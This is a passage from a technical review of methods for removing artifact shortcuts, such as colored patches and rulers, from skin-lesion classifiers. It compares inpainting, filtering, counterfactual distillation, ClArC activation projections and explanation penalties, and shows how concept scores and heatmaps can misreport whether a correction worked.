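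The erasure test has its own weakness because it uses the same inpainting network as the correction. Only benign images had patches, so after the correction only benign training images contained artificial skin. If the classifier learned to associate artificial skin with benign lesions, erasing a patch from a test image would replace one benign cue with another, so the diagnosis would stay the same and the classifier would pass the test.

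Nauta and colleagues considered this possibility and found little evidence for it, but their figures leave some room for doubt. Inpainting a random area reduced the share of malignant lesions detected by 7.5 percentage points in the retrained classifier, compared with 3.2 in the original. It also increased the share of benign lesions correctly classified by 4.6 points, compared with 2.2. Both shifts toward benign were about twice as large after retraining, as would happen if the classifier had learned a weak new shortcut. If the problem arises, they propose including randomly inpainted images in the training data.

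### Filtering out images with artifacts

Filtering leaves no editing traces because it doesn't change the remaining images. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao tested filtering in June 2026 with a system that describes images in short phrases. They trained the system on photographs of plants and animals, favoring phrases that fit one image better than others. When they applied it to ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without being given a list of artifacts to look for.

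The classifier in this experiment is simple. A separate model scores how well an image matches each phrase, and a logistic regression combines the scores into a diagnosis. The correction had four steps:

1. Group similar phrases and keep the ten groups that best identify images from an ISIC collection of benign lesions with colored patches. This step requires labels for the patches.
2. Give each training image its highest score for any of the ten groups.
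3. Remove the images above a threshold, which came to 6,463.
4. Retrain the logistic regression on the rest.

Pasting a patch onto a correctly classified malignant image made the diagnosis wrong in 74.9% of cases before filtering and 59.9% after, so four-fifths of the effect remained.

Incomplete filtering could explain part of this. The filter found only 83.4% of the images with patches, although 95.5% of the images it removed had them. This implies that about 1,200 images with patches remained, all of them benign, so a patch still always meant a benign lesion. The classifier also kept its scores for phrases about patches, and retraining didn't force it to ignore those scores.

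The 15-point improvement may also overstate the change in reliance. Filtering removed mostly benign images, which raised the share of malignant lesions in the training data. This alone could push predictions toward malignant and make flips to benign less common. Removing the same number of patch-free benign images instead would have been a useful control. Xiang and colleagues also tested each classifier on the malignant images it had classified correctly, so the two percentages may describe different sets of lesions.

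### Generating counterfactual images

The corrections so far require someone to identify the artifact. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead looks for whatever changes the classifier's answer:

1. A generator alters each training image just enough to flip the classifier's diagnosis, while keeping the image realistic.
2. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the correct diagnosis has changed too.
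3. If it has, the developer discards the new image. If it hasn't, the generator probably changed a shortcut, and the image joins the training set with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier and can repeat the process.

For example, the generator might add a colored patch to a melanoma, causing the classifier to label it benign. A dermatologist would still label it a melanoma, and the training set would gain a melanoma with a patch, a kind of image that the ISIC data lack.

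Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other corrections in April 2026. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. The other methods were:

- **DFR**, which retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group
- **Group DRO**, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors
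- **P-ClArC**, which removes the artifact's direction from the network's activations
- **RR-ClArC**, which penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction

None of the five datasets contains skin lesions. In Squares, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Two datasets use photographs of celebrities, one for recognizing smiles, with a watermark as the shortcut, and one for recognizing blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples with and without breast cancer, whose color depends on the hospital. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading sign of their maturity.

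For every dataset except Follicles, Delzer and Bender made two versions with 800 training images each. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images. In the asymmetric version, half of the images in one class had the shortcut feature, compared with 2% in the other. The rarest groups had eight training images each. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, across the four combinations of class and shortcut. The other four methods received correct group labels, which CFKD does not need.

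| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
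| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, it didn't change the average, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. P-ClArC improved the average in every test, but usually by less than CFKD.

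CFKD used a teacher that a hospital could not easily reproduce, a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer who had such data for skin lesions could train the classifier directly on them. A human teacher would have to judge about 4,000 generated images per dataset, since the method made four from each training and validation image. Dermatologists would also find some of these images difficult to judge, because the diagnosis of a real lesion often depends on a biopsy, and a generated lesion has no tissue to examine.

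The other methods also have a practical problem, because someone has to supply the group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to get them by clustering heatmaps but could not get usable labels for four of the nine tests. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had only 32 images for retraining in every test except Follicles, so the ranking might change with more data.

To show that CFKD removes reliance on colored patches, researchers would still have to apply it to skin images and run an insertion test, because group accuracy is only indirect evidence of reliance.

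### When a heatmap decides what to edit

*CAMEO*, published in September 2026, argues against generated images because a generator could alter a lesion's border or color without anyone noticing, leaving the image with a diagnosis that no longer fits. The *CAMEO* method copies the lesion unchanged and paints artificial skin around it. To find the lesion, it combines two kinds of heatmap from the classifier it is meant to correct and keeps the area with the highest importance.

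An error in the heatmap can therefore enter the training data. In HAM10000 images, the heatmaps highlight a ruler in the upper right corner. Without a safeguard, the method would treat the ruler as part of the lesion and replace the skin around it, preserving the artifact that the correction should remove. The researchers therefore set the heatmap to zero in the top 30% and right 40% of each image before making the mask. This only works for artifacts in that corner, so a ruler or an ink mark elsewhere could still end up in the mask.

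The masks are also inaccurate. Their average overlap with outlines drawn by dermatologists (the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either) was 0.42. Simply separating dark pixels from light ones scored 0.55. If a mask misses part of a melanoma, that part is painted over and the image keeps its label.

An earlier version of *CAMEO* filled the background with a single flat color. The resulting classifier correctly labeled 78.7% of ordinary test images but only 56.4% of images with swapped backgrounds, barely better than guessing. The researchers conclude that the flat color had become a new shortcut. The final version uses textured skin, but it also edits both classes equally, so both changes may have contributed to the fix.

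When the researchers swapped backgrounds by placing 150 lesions on six artificial skin tones each, the final classifier's diagnosis flipped in 5.4% of cases, compared with 19.8% for a classifier trained on unedited images. But they made the test images with the same masking and painting procedure as the training images. On 100 real photographs of darker skin, accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. Those photographs differ from the training data in many ways, so this result doesn't isolate reliance on the background, but it provides little evidence that the improvement carries over to real patients.

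The elaborate masks and skin tones may not have been necessary for the improvement either. A version with random backgrounds instead of realistic skin tones did about as well on the swapped images (81.6% accuracy, compared with 81.0%). On ordinary images, the share of heatmap importance inside the lesion fell from 55% to 44% after the correction. An auditor using only those heatmaps would have concluded that the classifier had come to rely more on the background, but the swap test indicated the opposite.

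## Does suppressing an artifact's direction inside the network work?

Changing the network's activations takes less work than changing the training images. If an artifact moves a layer's activations in a consistent direction, a developer can cancel movement in that direction before it affects the diagnosis. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced a family of such methods, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). In later tests, these methods sometimes reduced reliance on the artifact and sometimes ruined the classifier. They also invalidate the most obvious check, a concept score for the suppressed direction.

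### Two ways to estimate the direction

To estimate the direction, a developer collects a layer's activations aᵢ for example images and labels each one tᵢ = 1 if it shows the artifact and 0 if not. The usual method trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations and takes its weights as the direction. *Navigating Neural Space* calls these weights a filter and proposes a "pattern" instead, which predicts the activations from the label. Leaving out a term that keeps the filter's weights small, the two methods are:

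filter q: minimize Σ (tᵢ − q·aᵢ − b)²

pattern p: minimize Σ ‖aᵢ − tᵢp − b‖², which gives p = cov(a, t) / var(t).

With yes-or-no labels, the pattern is the mean activation of the images with the artifact minus the mean of those without it. Dividing either result by its length gives the unit vector v.

The filter and the pattern differ because the direction that best detects an artifact is not always the direction in which the artifact moves the activations. Suppose a ruler raises activation a₁ by 1, while bright lighting raises a₁ and a₂ equally. A classifier can detect rulers perfectly from a₁ − a₂, because the subtraction cancels the lighting, so the filter points along (1, −1). But adding a ruler moves the activations along (1, 0). The pattern recovers (1, 0) as long as the lighting is the same on average in images with and without rulers.

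In a test with timestamps inserted into ISIC 2019 images, filters were better at separating images with timestamps from those without, but patterns came closer to the true direction in every convolutional layer of VGG16. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which direction to suppress. Differences in scale between activations also distort filters. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the artifact's effect on it grows by the same factor, but the weight the probe needs shrinks by that factor.

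If the images with rulers also contain more irregular borders, a pattern computed as a difference in means includes both the rulers and the borders. Delzer and Bender recommend using images from a single class, since otherwise the direction mixes the artifact with the diagnosis. Even then, the direction would include lesion size if the melanomas with rulers tended to be larger than those without.

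### The ClArC methods

P-ClArC (projective ClArC) inserts an extra step after the chosen layer:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz.

Here I is the identity matrix and z is the mean activation of artifact-free images. The first term removes the activations' component along v, and the second adds back the average component for artifact-free images. In the earlier ruler example, where a₂ marks the ruler and the malignant logit is 3a₁ + 2a₂, the step with v = (0, 1) changes the activations from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and lowers the logit from 8 to 6, as if the ruler were gone. If the artifact occurs with only one diagnosis in the training data, the developer may not need to retrain anything.

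A-ClArC (augmentative ClArC) uses the same formula but takes z from images that do contain the artifact. The later layers then receive activations that indicate a ruler in every image, so the developer must retrain those layers until they no longer use the ruler to make predictions.

RR-ClArC (right-reason ClArC) has no projection. The developer continues training the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction:

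loss = classification loss + λ(∇z_m(a)·v)².

The squared quantity is the sensitivity defined earlier, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The developer can also apply the penalty only to selected diagnoses.

*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced R-ClArC (reactive ClArC), the newest of the four. It applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the artifact or the network predicts a diagnosis that goes with it. Bareeva and colleagues developed it because P-ClArC assumes that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to v, which is rarely true.

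### Why the same direction cannot test the correction

After P-ClArC, an auditor might check the network by measuring its sensitivity along v again. The result will be zero whether or not the correction worked. Let g be the part of the network after the projection, so that the corrected logit is g(h(a)). Moving the activations any distance ε along v gives

h(a + εv) = h(a) + ε(I − vvᵀ)v = h(a) + ε(v − v(vᵀv)) = h(a),

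because v has length 1 and so vᵀv = 1. The input to g stays the same, so the logit does too. The sensitivity is zero for every image, and a TCAV score computed from it has only rounding errors to count. A probe that reads the projected activations along v also fails, because vᵀh(a) equals vᵀz for every image.

This derivation does not depend on the artifact, so the result would be the same for a random v. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the artifact's direction. (The cosine is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.) Projecting out the random direction would leave about 99.9% of the artifact's effect on the activations, and the concept score would still be perfect.

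The score also depends on where the auditor measures it. In the ruler example, the sensitivity is 0 just before the projection but still 2 just after it, because P-ClArC did not change the later layers. The 2 is as misleading as the 0, because rulers no longer affect this network's output.

RR-ClArC does not guarantee a sensitivity of zero, but its penalty is the square of the same score, so a low score afterward shows that training reduced the quantity it penalized. Anders and colleagues used concept directions both to verify that a network was sensitive to an artifact and to correct it, which is reasonable as long as the verification comes first.

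### When the estimated direction is wrong

Let u be the true direction, so that adding the artifact moves the activations by s·u, and suppose its cosine with the estimated direction v is 0.8. After the projection, the shift is

s(I − vvᵀ)u = s(u − 0.8v), with length s√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6s.

So 60% of the shift survives a fairly good estimate. Even a cosine of 0.95 would leave 31%.

The effect on the diagnosis depends on how the later layers use what remains of the artifact's shift. In the invented examples below, u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0, 1), so the artifact shifts the activations by (0.6, 0.8) before the projection and (0.6, 0) after it.

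| Malignant logit | Artifact's effect before projection | Artifact's effect after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 3a₁ | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2a₁ − a₂ | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Sensitivity along v is zero in all three corrected networks, but reliance fell in the first, stayed the same in the second and tripled in the third. The third network had two effects that partly canceled each other, and the projection removed one of them.

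Estimates for real artifacts are often much worse than 0.8. Bareeva and colleagues pasted artifacts cut from ISIC 2019 images into other images, recorded how the activations moved, and compared this with the estimated patterns. They estimated each pattern once from ordinary images and once from pairs of images with and without a pasted artifact. "Band-aid" is apparently their name for the colored patch, and a "reflection" is a bright spot from a light source. The last column applies the formula above to the better estimate, which gives an upper limit on the average share because the cosines are averages over many images.

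| Artifact | Network | Cosine, ordinary images | Cosine, pairs | Shift that survives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | VGG16 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 81% |
| Band-aid | ResNet18 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 91% |
| Skin marker | VGG16 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 79% |
| Skin marker | ResNet18 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 91% |
| Reflection | VGG16 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 39% |
| Reflection | ResNet18 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 79% |

For band-aids in a third network, EfficientNet-B0, the estimate from ordinary images had a cosine of −0.08 with the actual shift, so the two were unrelated. These figures do not measure the remaining reliance, because part of each shift is specific to the image, such as the loss of whatever the pasted object covers, and may hardly affect the diagnosis.

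### Results for band-aids, rulers and skin markers

*Navigating Neural Space* tested RR-ClArC on three artifacts in ISIC 2019. To avoid scoring the correction with the direction it had penalized, the researchers made a separate "ground-truth" direction for every test image. They pasted the artifact into the image and subtracted the old activations from the new ones:

v_true(x) = a(x with artifact) − a(x).

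If v had missed part of the artifact's effect, this direction could still reveal it. They also measured accuracy on ordinary images and on copies with the artifact pasted into every image. These are the accuracies, in percent, for corrections that used the pattern:

| Network | Artifact | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Pasted artifact, before | Pasted artifact, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
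| VGG16 | Band-aid | 83 | 82 | 75 | 79 |
| VGG16 | Ruler | 83 | 82 | 72 | 79 |
| VGG16 | Skin marker | 83 | 82 | 75 | 75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Band-aid | 87 | 84 | 82 | 79 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ruler | 87 | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Skin marker | 87 | 86 | 82 | 81 |

The correction worked fairly well for VGG16 with rulers, where the accuracy gap between ordinary and edited images shrank from 11 points to 3. It did almost nothing with skin markers. For EfficientNet-B0 with band-aids, accuracy fell by 3 points on both kinds of image, so the gap stayed at 5. Yet an auditor who saw only the two audit signals would have reported modest progress, because the band-aid's attribution share fell from 37% to 34% and the TCAV score's distance from the neutral value of 0.5 fell from 0.20 to 0.14.

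Even a perfect correction might not close the accuracy gap, because pasted objects can cover part of the lesion. The software that located the artifacts for cutting and pasting also made mistakes.

Results were clearer in an experiment with an artificial shortcut, in which researchers put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images and trained VGG16 on the altered dataset. Its accuracy was 82% on clean test images and 28% when every test image had a timestamp. Correcting the model with the pattern raised accuracy on the timestamped images to 69%, while a filter from logistic regression raised it only to 37%. But the TCAV score, computed with the ground-truth directions, was slightly closer to neutral for the filter (a distance of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the pattern). This difference is within the margin of error, so the score did not distinguish a correction that mostly worked from one that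 mostly failed. Using a separate direction to compute TCAV avoids the circularity, but the score still does not measure the size of the effect.

### Damage to lesion features

In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues used P-ClArC to suppress band-aids, skin markers and reflections in networks trained on ISIC 2019. The table shows percent accuracy on images without these artifacts and on a test set with a reflection pasted into every image. The R-ClArC version shown applied suppression only when it detected an artifact and the network predicted a matching diagnosis.

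| Test images | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | R-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without artifacts | ResNet18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| Without artifacts | VGG16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| Without artifacts | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| Reflection in every image | ResNet18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| Reflection in every image | VGG16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| Reflection in every image | EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

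P-ClArC lowered the networks' accuracy by 16 to 34 points on images that needed no correction, because the suppressed directions also carried information about the lesions. Images without reflections still varied along the reflection direction in ResNet18, and those with pale skin or white patches scored especially high. Bareeva and colleagues note that such features could matter for the diagnosis.

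EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 82.0 to 8.5, probably because it stopped distinguishing between lesions altogether. A network that gives every image the same diagnosis and is right 51.5% of the time would have an F1 score of 68 for that diagnosis and 0 for the other seven in the dataset, which averages to 8.5.

A network that gives the same answer for every image would pass any insertion test, because inserting an artifact never changes its answer. An auditor therefore has to check accuracy on ordinary images as well as reliance.

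R-ClArC avoided nearly all of this damage, but it also corrected less. With reflections in every image, VGG16 reached only 27.4%, about half its result with P-ClArC. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger the correction. The reflection detector for VGG16 had classified 93% of held-out images correctly, but that did not guarantee good performance on pasted reflections. When the conditions are not met, R-ClArC leaves the original network's reliance unchanged, so an audit should include artifacts that the detector is likely to miss.

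### Results from 2026

Delzer and Bender also report worst-group accuracy in the reproducibility study described earlier, where RR-ClArC and P-ClArC ranked second and third on average. Both methods raised it in all nine tests, but it stayed below 50% in four tests with P-ClArC and one with RR-ClArC. On the asymmetric version of the smile dataset, P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.0% to 14.3%.

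Random guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a score of 14.3% suggests that the watermark still usually overrode the smile, even though the projection had made the network's sensitivity along v exactly zero. Some shortcuts in these non-skin datasets, such as gender, are probably harder to capture with one direction than a ruler is.

RR-ClArC's average accuracy on the ovarian follicle images fell from 79.8% to 68.8% when the correct labels were replaced with labels estimated by clustering heatmaps. This was below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC's accuracy rose slightly to 78.3% with the same estimated labels. For most of the datasets, the validation set had only two images in each of the rarest groups, so the choice of the best settings depended partly on chance.

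A method from March 2026 changes the network's weights and does not require a concept direction estimated from many labeled images. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start from an image with an artifact and a cleaned copy. For the ISIC images, they covered colored patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The method then works as follows:

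1. Compare the network's outputs for the two images and calculate how much each layer's features contribute to the difference.
2. Choose the layer where an edit should reduce the difference most.
3. Change that layer's weights from W to W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here k is the layer's input for the image with the patch, and C summarizes the inputs the layer normally receives. The vector Λ is chosen so that k produces the same output as the cleaned image.
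4. Repeat until the difference is small enough or the loss of overall accuracy exceeds a set limit.

The edit changes how the layer responds to inputs that resemble k, after adjusting for what is common in other images. Like P-ClArC, it acts on one direction at a time, but the layer can change from round to round.

Yang and colleagues tested it on an EfficientNet-B4 network that had learned to associate colored patches with benign lesions. These are the accuracies in percent:

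| Correction | Cleaned images used | All test images | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Rectification, last layer only | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Rectification, chosen layers | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Rectification nearly closed the gap with almost no loss of accuracy on benign lesions without patches, whereas A-ClArC lost 7 points on those lesions. The ranking of the last three methods is less certain. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 images per set, and chance could easily produce differences of 5 points in sets that small.

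The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance. If lesions photographed with patches are easier to recognize as benign, as Nauta and colleagues suggested, a classifier that ignored the patches should still do somewhat better on those images, and a gap near zero could indicate overcorrection. The more important test for patients would be to paste patches onto malignant lesions and count how many the rectified network misses, which the comparison of benign lesions doesn't measure.

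The skin comparison did not include P-ClArC, but Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, after adding a logo to half the training images of one class. P-ClArC reduced the accuracy gap between images of that class with and without the logo from 5.6 points to 0.2. The gap closed because the network could hardly recognize the class anymore, with accuracy on the images without the logo falling from 94.4% to 16.9%.

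### How the artifact can return after retraining

Some of these methods require further training, and developers may also fine-tune a network after P-ClArC to recover lost accuracy. Delzer and Bender warn developers to retrain only the layers after the projection. If the earlier layers also change, they may encode the artifact in a new direction that v does not cover.

The ruler example shows how this could happen. The malignant logit is 3a₁ + 2a₂, a ruler shifts the activations by (0, 1), and the projection deletes the second activation. If rulers still predict melanoma in the training images, the training favors any change that lets rulers raise a₁. If a ruler comes to shift the activations by (0.5, 1), the projection still deletes the 1, but the remaining 0.5 raises the logit by 1.5, which is three-quarters of the ruler's original effect of 2.

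The sensitivity along v is still zero, because the derivation holds whatever the earlier layers do. To detect the change, the auditor would have to re-estimate the direction from the retrained network or run an insertion test. The same problem could affect RR-ClArC if a developer trains all the layers but keeps the original v. Delzer and Bender base the warning on reasoning and did not measure how often re-encoding occurs.

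Projecting out a correctly estimated direction can leave some of the artifact's effect in the activations if that effect isn't linear. Suppose a ruler on the left of the image shifts the activations by (−1, 1) and one on the right shifts them by (1, 1). If both positions are equally common, the average shift is (0, 1), and the projection removes it. The ruler still shifts the first activation by −1 or 1, which averages to zero. If that activation is 0 in images without rulers, recomputing the pattern would give no direction, and a linear probe would have an AUC of 50%.

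A later layer could still detect the ruler by computing

max(0, a₁) + max(0, −a₁),

which is 1 with a ruler on either side and 0 without one. Networks compute functions like max(0, a) routinely. If the original network already used this signal, the projection would not stop it, and if it didn't, fine-tuning the later layers on the same biased images could teach it to.

Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a single direction may not eliminate an artifact's influence, but their experiments do not show whether any remaining influence comes from nonlinear traces or poorly estimated directions. A developer could suppress more directions, but this risks deleting more information about the lesion. A nonlinear probe might find a remaining trace, but only a test of behavior, such as an insertion test, can show whether the network uses it.

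## Does penalizing explanations change the prediction or only the explanation?

A third kind of correction adds a penalty to the training loss. The developer marks the artifact in each image, and the network is penalized when a heatmap assigns importance to the marked pixels. Such penalties have removed most of the reliance on some simple synthetic artifacts. With real colored patches, they improve the penalized heatmap, but other heatmaps sometimes still highlight the patches. The usual test images contain no melanomas with patches, so they cannot show whether the corrected networks would miss fewer such melanomas.

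### Penalizing gradients

The general form of the loss is

loss = prediction error + λ · (importance assigned to the artifact).

Ordinary training minimizes the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. RR-ClArC has the same form but penalizes sensitivity to a concept direction instead of to pixels.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the best-known version, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), in 2017. It measures importance by the gradient:

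penalty = Σᵢ (mᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ)².

Here f is the network's output, xᵢ is a pixel value, and the mask mᵢ is 1 for artifact pixels and 0 for all others. In images without the artifact, the mask is 0 everywhere and the penalty has no effect, so the network may still learn to use the artifact's absence.

A low penalty does not guarantee low reliance. Suppose a patch changes each pixel it covers from 0 to 1 and lowers the malignant logit by 2 in total. If one pixel carries the whole effect, its gradient is −2 and the penalty is 4. If 5,000 pixels share the effect equally, each has a gradient of −0.0004 and the penalty is only 0.0008, even though the patch still lowers the logit by 2.

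Like a concept score, the penalty can miss a patch's effect on the logit where the logit has leveled off. Let r be the color of the patch area, from 0 for skin to 1 for a patch, and suppose this area adds −2(3r² − 2r³) to the malignant logit. The slope is −12r(1 − r), which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1. Every training image has one of these two values, so the penalty is zero even though the patch lowers the logit by 2.

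### CDEP

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, proposed a penalty with a different measure of importance. Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), divides every activation into a part β that comes from the artifact and a part γ that comes from the rest of the image. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for passing the two parts through the network:

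- Where a layer computes weighted sums, it applies its weights to β and γ separately and splits any constant term in proportion to the size of the results.
- Where a layer computes max(0, a), the new β is max(0, β) and the new γ is max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β).

At the network's output, β and γ add up to the logit, and CDEP penalizes the size of β. Spreading an effect over many pixels does not lower the penalty, because β covers the whole patch. CDEP also needs less computation than RRR when the developer trains only the last layers, and it avoids calculating gradients of gradients.

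The second rule can miss a patch's effect when the patch lowers an activation, though. Suppose an activation for irregular borders receives γ = 5 from the lesion and β = −3 from a patch. The result is max(0, 2) = 2, compared with 5 if the patch contributed nothing. The rule assigns max(0, −3) = 0 to the patch and 2 to the rest of the image. A network that used patches to suppress its evidence for melanoma could therefore get a perfect score. It is unclear how often trained networks do this.

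In 2020, Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 ISIC images, of which 2,282 were malignant. Only benign images had colored patches, as in the collection Nauta and colleagues used. To find the patches, the team used software to divide each image into regions and picked out those whose color differed from light skin. They then trained the last layers of a VGG16 network. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs.

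| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, images without patches | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 87 | 93 | 56 | 56 |
| No penalty, patch images left out | 88 | 93 | 59 | 58 |
| RRR | 75 | 86 | 46 | 44 |
| CDEP | 89 | 94 | 61 | 60 |

CDEP did slightly better than leaving out the images with patches. In 2021, Singh and colleagues reported higher figures for the same experiment. On images without patches, the AUC was 93 with no penalty and 95 with CDEP. CDEP's advantage was again 2 points, but the AUC without a penalty was 6 points higher than in the earlier report. RRR may have performed poorly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and kept them from searching more widely for good settings.

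These figures do not measure reliance on patches, because the network cannot use patches in images without them, and relying on patches helps in the full test set, where every patch is on a benign image. Including the patch images raised the AUC by 6 points without a penalty and by 5 with CDEP. But it also rose by 5 points for the network that had never seen a patch in training, which supports Nauta and colleagues' suggestion that these lesions are easier to recognize as benign. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, which may be why these lesions are easier to recognize.

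*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports accuracy by group for both kinds of penalty on ISIC images. CDEP and a gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches but lowered it on cancers. A network that had only become more likely to predict "benign" would show the same pattern.

Rieger and colleagues also ran two experiments that did measure reliance, using handwritten digits. In the first, a gray square in the corner of each training image indicated the digit. Accuracy on test images with uninformative squares was 60.1% without a penalty, 97.2% with CDEP and 99.0% with RRR. In the second, each digit had its own color in training, and the test images had the colors reversed. Accuracy was 0.2% both without a penalty and with RRR, and 31.0% with CDEP, compared with 10% for random guessing. Penalties can change predictions, but they worked far better when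 the artifact occupied different pixels from the digit. Color shifts between scanners would be more like the second experiment.

### The same diagnoses with a different heatmap

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a heatmap can change almost completely while the predictions stay the same. Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible grids of pixel values. Training determines how the output changes from one realistic image to another, but hardly constrains how it responds to unrealistic changes, such as faint random noise. A gradient includes both kinds of change, and far more directions are unrealistic than realistic.

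More precisely, assume that realistic images form a smooth surface S with d dimensions, inside a space with one dimension for each of the D pixel values. Take any classifier g with bounded gradients and any target heatmap t. Then another classifier g̃ exists such that, for every image x in S,

g̃(x) = g(x) and (1/D) Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − tᵢ(x))² ≤ d/D,

where h is the gradient heatmap of g̃ and all heatmap values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. To see why, choose coordinates so that d of them run along the surface. The outputs of g determine the gradient in those d directions, and each contributes at most 1 to the sum. In the other D − d directions, g̃ can match the target exactly. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528. If realistic skin images varied in 1,000 independent ways, the average squared error would be at most 0.007.

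Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that decides on loans. Its classifier adds up three inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

- gender (1 for men and −1 for women), with a weight of 0.9
- income, with a weight of 0.1
- taxes paid, with a weight of 0

Taxes are always 40% of income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing a single decision. Adding it 1,000 times turns the weights from (0.9, 0.1, 0) into (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

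For a man with an income of 2 who pays taxes of 0.8, the total is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 with the old weights and 0.9 + 800.2 − 800 = 1.1 with the new ones. For a woman with the same income and taxes, the total is −0.7 both times. Their approval probabilities are 0.75 and 0.33 under either classifier, but gender's share of the total weight falls from 90% to 0.06%. An auditor who looked at the weights would conclude that the new classifier ignores gender, even though changing only an applicant's gender would reveal the same discrimination as before.

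In this example, the weight on gender itself is still 0.9, so a penalty on that weight would still detect the reliance on gender. But if the bank added another input that always matched gender, it could move the 0.9 to that input and satisfy this penalty too.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues trained the second classifier with the loss

Σ ‖g̃(x) − g(x)‖² + γ Σ ‖h(x) − t‖²,

where γ sets the weight of the heatmap term. They chose a target heatmap in the shape of the number 42 and used images of digits, clothing and everyday objects. The new heatmaps closely resembled the target, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single manipulated network fooled three different gradient-based heatmap methods.

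The second term of this loss is an explanation penalty. If the target is zero inside the artifact mask and the rest of the heatmap is unconstrained, the loss differs from a correction only in its first term, which rewards agreement with the original network instead of with the labels. On biased training images, these two kinds of agreement can be equivalent. If patches already help the original network classify every training image correctly, a network that keeps the same answers also matches the labels. The prediction error then does not favor removing the reliance on patches over hiding it.

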